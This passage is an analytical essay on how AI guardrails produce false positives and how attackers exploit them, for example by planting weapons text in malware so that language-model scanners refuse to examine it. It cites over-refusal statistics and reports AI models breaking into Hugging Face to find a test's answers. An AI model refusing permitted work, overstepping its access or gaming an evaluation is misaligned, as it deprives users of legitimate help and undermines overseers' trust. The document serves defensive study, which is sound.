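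A limit can also make the attack easier. Suppose the assistant in the newsroom has seen 95 genuine videos from a town and 5 fakes, and 60 of the genuine ones came from the local newspaper. Without a limit, an attacker needs 19 more fakes to push their share above 20%. If the assistant counts only five videos per source, the genuine total falls to 40, and the attacker needs six more fakes from two accounts. The operator could exempt the newspaper after checking that it is reliable, but would then have to find and approve reliable sources everywhere the assistant is used.

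**Signed records of origin** give genuine items a mark that is hard to forge. A camera or editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed since. The record identifies the signer, but it can't show that the scene was real, because someone could photograph a fake on a screen.

These records disadvantage people who don't have them. In the earlier example of 950 genuine items and 50 fakes, if only genuine items carry records and 79% of them do, about 200 genuine items are left without one, alongside the 50 fakes. An item without a record is then 20% likely to be fake. If any more genuine items get records, it becomes rational to reject every item without one, even if no attacker has planted any fakes. An attacker can cause this sooner by planting some. When 60% of genuine items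 have records, 46 more fakes are enough.

The people left out may include owners of older phones, people whose messaging apps strip the record from files, and witnesses who would be in danger if a file could identify them. A judge can't count a signature as evidence that an item is genuine without counting its absence as some evidence against it. But it can give more weight to the harm to people it wrongly rejects. If the judge counted the owner's loss as well as its own, as in the earlier example, it would not reject unsigned items until nearly 90% of genuine ones were signed. It can also look for other evidence, such as a second recording of the same event.

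**Appeals** can correct a system's mistake, but only if the person affected knows about it. Zac Plansky knew that Amazon had suspended the account, but a job applicant would not know that a model had refused to summarise their CV, and the owner of a web page would not know that an AI assistant had declined to read it. People also need to know the evidence behind a decision to argue against it. But giving reasons helps attackers too. In the tests on fact-checking systems, attacks were more successful when the attacker could read the system's explanations.

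Operators can also use appeals to detect an attack. If 5% of appeals normally succeed, but 60% succeed among sellers of one product, someone may be framing those sellers. The operator should then recheck other decisions based on similar evidence, including those nobody appealed. An attacker could try to hide this pattern by filing many hopeless appeals in the same category, which would lower the success rate and delay honest appeals.

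### Testing for induced false positives

Developers often test how easily harmful content can get past a guardrail, and they can use the same method to test how easily the guardrail can be made to block harmless content. The tester gives an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts to add or change text in harmless items, then counts how many the guardrail blocks. The tests should include cases in which the attacker controls only part of the input, such as a comment in a file, because few attackers can rewrite a user's request.

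If the attacker fails on all 300 items, the true success rate is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to attackers who use similar methods and make a similar number of attempts. Testers should also search for jailbreaks after every change, since a developer can reduce false positives just by making the guardrail more permissive.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests) and had not found one. It also reported that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. Neither figure measures how often someone could set off the filters on purpose. The tests of Fable 5.1 that paddo quotes come closer to measuring this. In one coding test, the system sent 95% of requests to the weaker model. The attackers were trying to take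 control of the agent, so the result doesn't measure how often they could trigger the filters if they tried, but it suggests that doing so would not be difficult.

### The argument for weaker refusals

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that heavy refusals create blind spots. This would justify making models less cautious only if four claims are true.

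1. Refusals respond to surface cues, such as alarming words, more than to what the user wants.
2. Attackers can plant those cues.
3. The resulting refusals help the attackers.
4. Weaker refusals would do less harm than the attacks.

**Surface cues.** Scale Labs studied conversations in which people defending computer systems asked language models for help. The models refused 12.2% of the time, although no attackers were involved. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs, which involves little language associated with attacks. They refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They also refused users more often when the users said they had permission for the work.

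These comparisons can't separate the effect of wording from that of the task, because people use the word "exploit" more when they ask about exploits. Users may also have mentioned permission mainly when they expected a refusal. The experiments that added single words to harmless prompts are better evidence that wording matters, though they used fairly small models. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored planted text in Guzmán Lorenzo's few tests. The claim is therefore well supported for small models and some guardrails, but much less so for the most capable models.

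A crude filter can make even a capable model refuse too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive filters, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter filters. According to paddo, it scored 55.8% on a set of difficult technical tasks, against 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable 5.1's security filters. Paddo notes that none of the tasks were about cybersecurity.

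The claim that attackers can plant cues is the easiest to accept. Malware authors have already put weapons text in their code, and anyone who can write in a document that a model reads could do the same. Some cues work on only one model, but an attacker who doesn't know which model a scanner uses can choose a subject that nearly all models refuse to discuss.

A refusal helps malware only when the scanner treats unexamined code as safe. Responding to the GuardBreaker case, ESET said that no single language model should have "the sole authority to decide that a piece of code is safe", and that a missing answer should lead to further checks. Zscaler likewise advises operators to escalate a refusal and never treat it as clearance. Socket, quoted by Schneier, says the trick works against "naive LLM-first triage systems". These companies sell security products, so they benefit from recommending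 more layers of defence. But the earlier arithmetic supports their advice, because a conventional scanner can still catch most of the malware that a model refuses to examine.

This reply doesn't cover people who themselves need the model's help. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a test of hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), guardrails blocked its staff's requests when they sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

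The real attack commands were enough to stop the investigation, without anyone planting text for that purpose. An intruder who wanted to slow down investigators could add much more such text to the records. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need open models because "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its advice to have a suitable model tested and ready before an attack would help even if companies made their guardrails more precise.

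The incident also shows a danger of weaker safeguards. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately loosened the guardrails of the models that carried out the break-in.

Whether weaker refusals are justified depends on which refusals a developer weakens. When Xue and colleagues changed a model's safety training, refusals of everyday questions fell by 36 percentage points, while compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 7 points. If the model gets 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, the change is worthwhile unless complying with a harmful request is more than about 5,100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Writing a rude poem is far below that threshold, but giving serious help with a biological weapon could be far above it. The percentages come from tests on a small model, so this calculation is only an illustration.

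Making models less cautious in general would also do little to stop the attacks on malware scanners. The attackers chose weapons as the topic because models are especially likely to refuse to discuss them, so the same comment would still work if developers relaxed the rules on everything else. Weakening refusals would stop these attacks only if developers relaxed the rules on weapons, where refusing matters most.

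There is little direct evidence about how much harm those refusals prevent. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a useful measure called *uplift*, which is how much a model's answer helps someone do something they could not otherwise have done, or could not have done as quickly or reliably. An answer adds little uplift if it is easy to find elsewhere. The charity Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. Its test used single questions with no follow-up or jailbreak, so it may underestimate what a persistent user could get.

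Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Fable or the other models in its class. Strict filters could have kept criminals away, but Fable was on sale for less than three months of that period, and criminals may not have switched to it yet.

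The strongest conclusion from the attacks is that models should refuse more precisely. For example, a scanner can describe what a malicious program does without answering a question about weapons in the program's comments. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes judging requests by their content, using rules that developers can adjust and outsiders can audit. It acknowledges that an attacker could still split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

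Developers can also monitor some requests instead of refusing them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it has answered, so a false alarm doesn't deprive the user of an answer. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of the flags will be correct, and an attacker could trigger more false flags to keep reviewers busy. Monitoring also comes too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

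### Anthropic's filters and special access

Anthropic chose to start with broad filters and narrow them later. At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for better filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

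Companies have also faced pressure to make refusals stricter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic suspended access to the model and brought it back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. A false negative had taken the whole product off the market, which gives a company a strong reason to accept false positives.

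In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology filter learns from, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. The number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results mostly got through, while virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained blocked. The September system card says that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin and would continue to block some harmless requests.

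Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, and Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before. If so, they have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which is better than just moving the decision threshold. But these figures don't show how many harmless requests the filters still block, so they don't establish that the false-positive rate fell. They also describe ordinary use, when nobody was trying to set the filters off.

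Anthropic offers professionals access to Mythos, the version of the model with more permissive filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Checking customers lowers the share of requests that come from criminals. Suppose one exploit request in 100 comes from a criminal when anyone can ask, but only one in 10,000 when the company has checked its customers. If helping a criminal is 1,000 times as bad as turning away a professional, the company should refuse when the chance of a criminal is above about 0.1%. It should then refuse the public and help the customers it has checked.

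Special access helps less if an organisation applies only after an attack has begun. Its usefulness also depends on the company approving the right people, and small organisations may find it harder to qualify. Without joining the cybersecurity programme, any business with a Claude Enterprise account can use Claude Security, a code scanner that runs on Mythos, but it can't use Mythos directly for other security work.

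Checking the customer also doesn't make the files they receive trustworthy, because a security company with special access will still scan malware written by strangers. When Anthropic introduced the two kinds of access, it lifted the security filters for one group and the biology and chemistry filters for the other. If the cybersecurity programme still works this way, a request about biological weapons hidden in malware, like the one in the Hades packages, could set off a filter that still applies to the security company.
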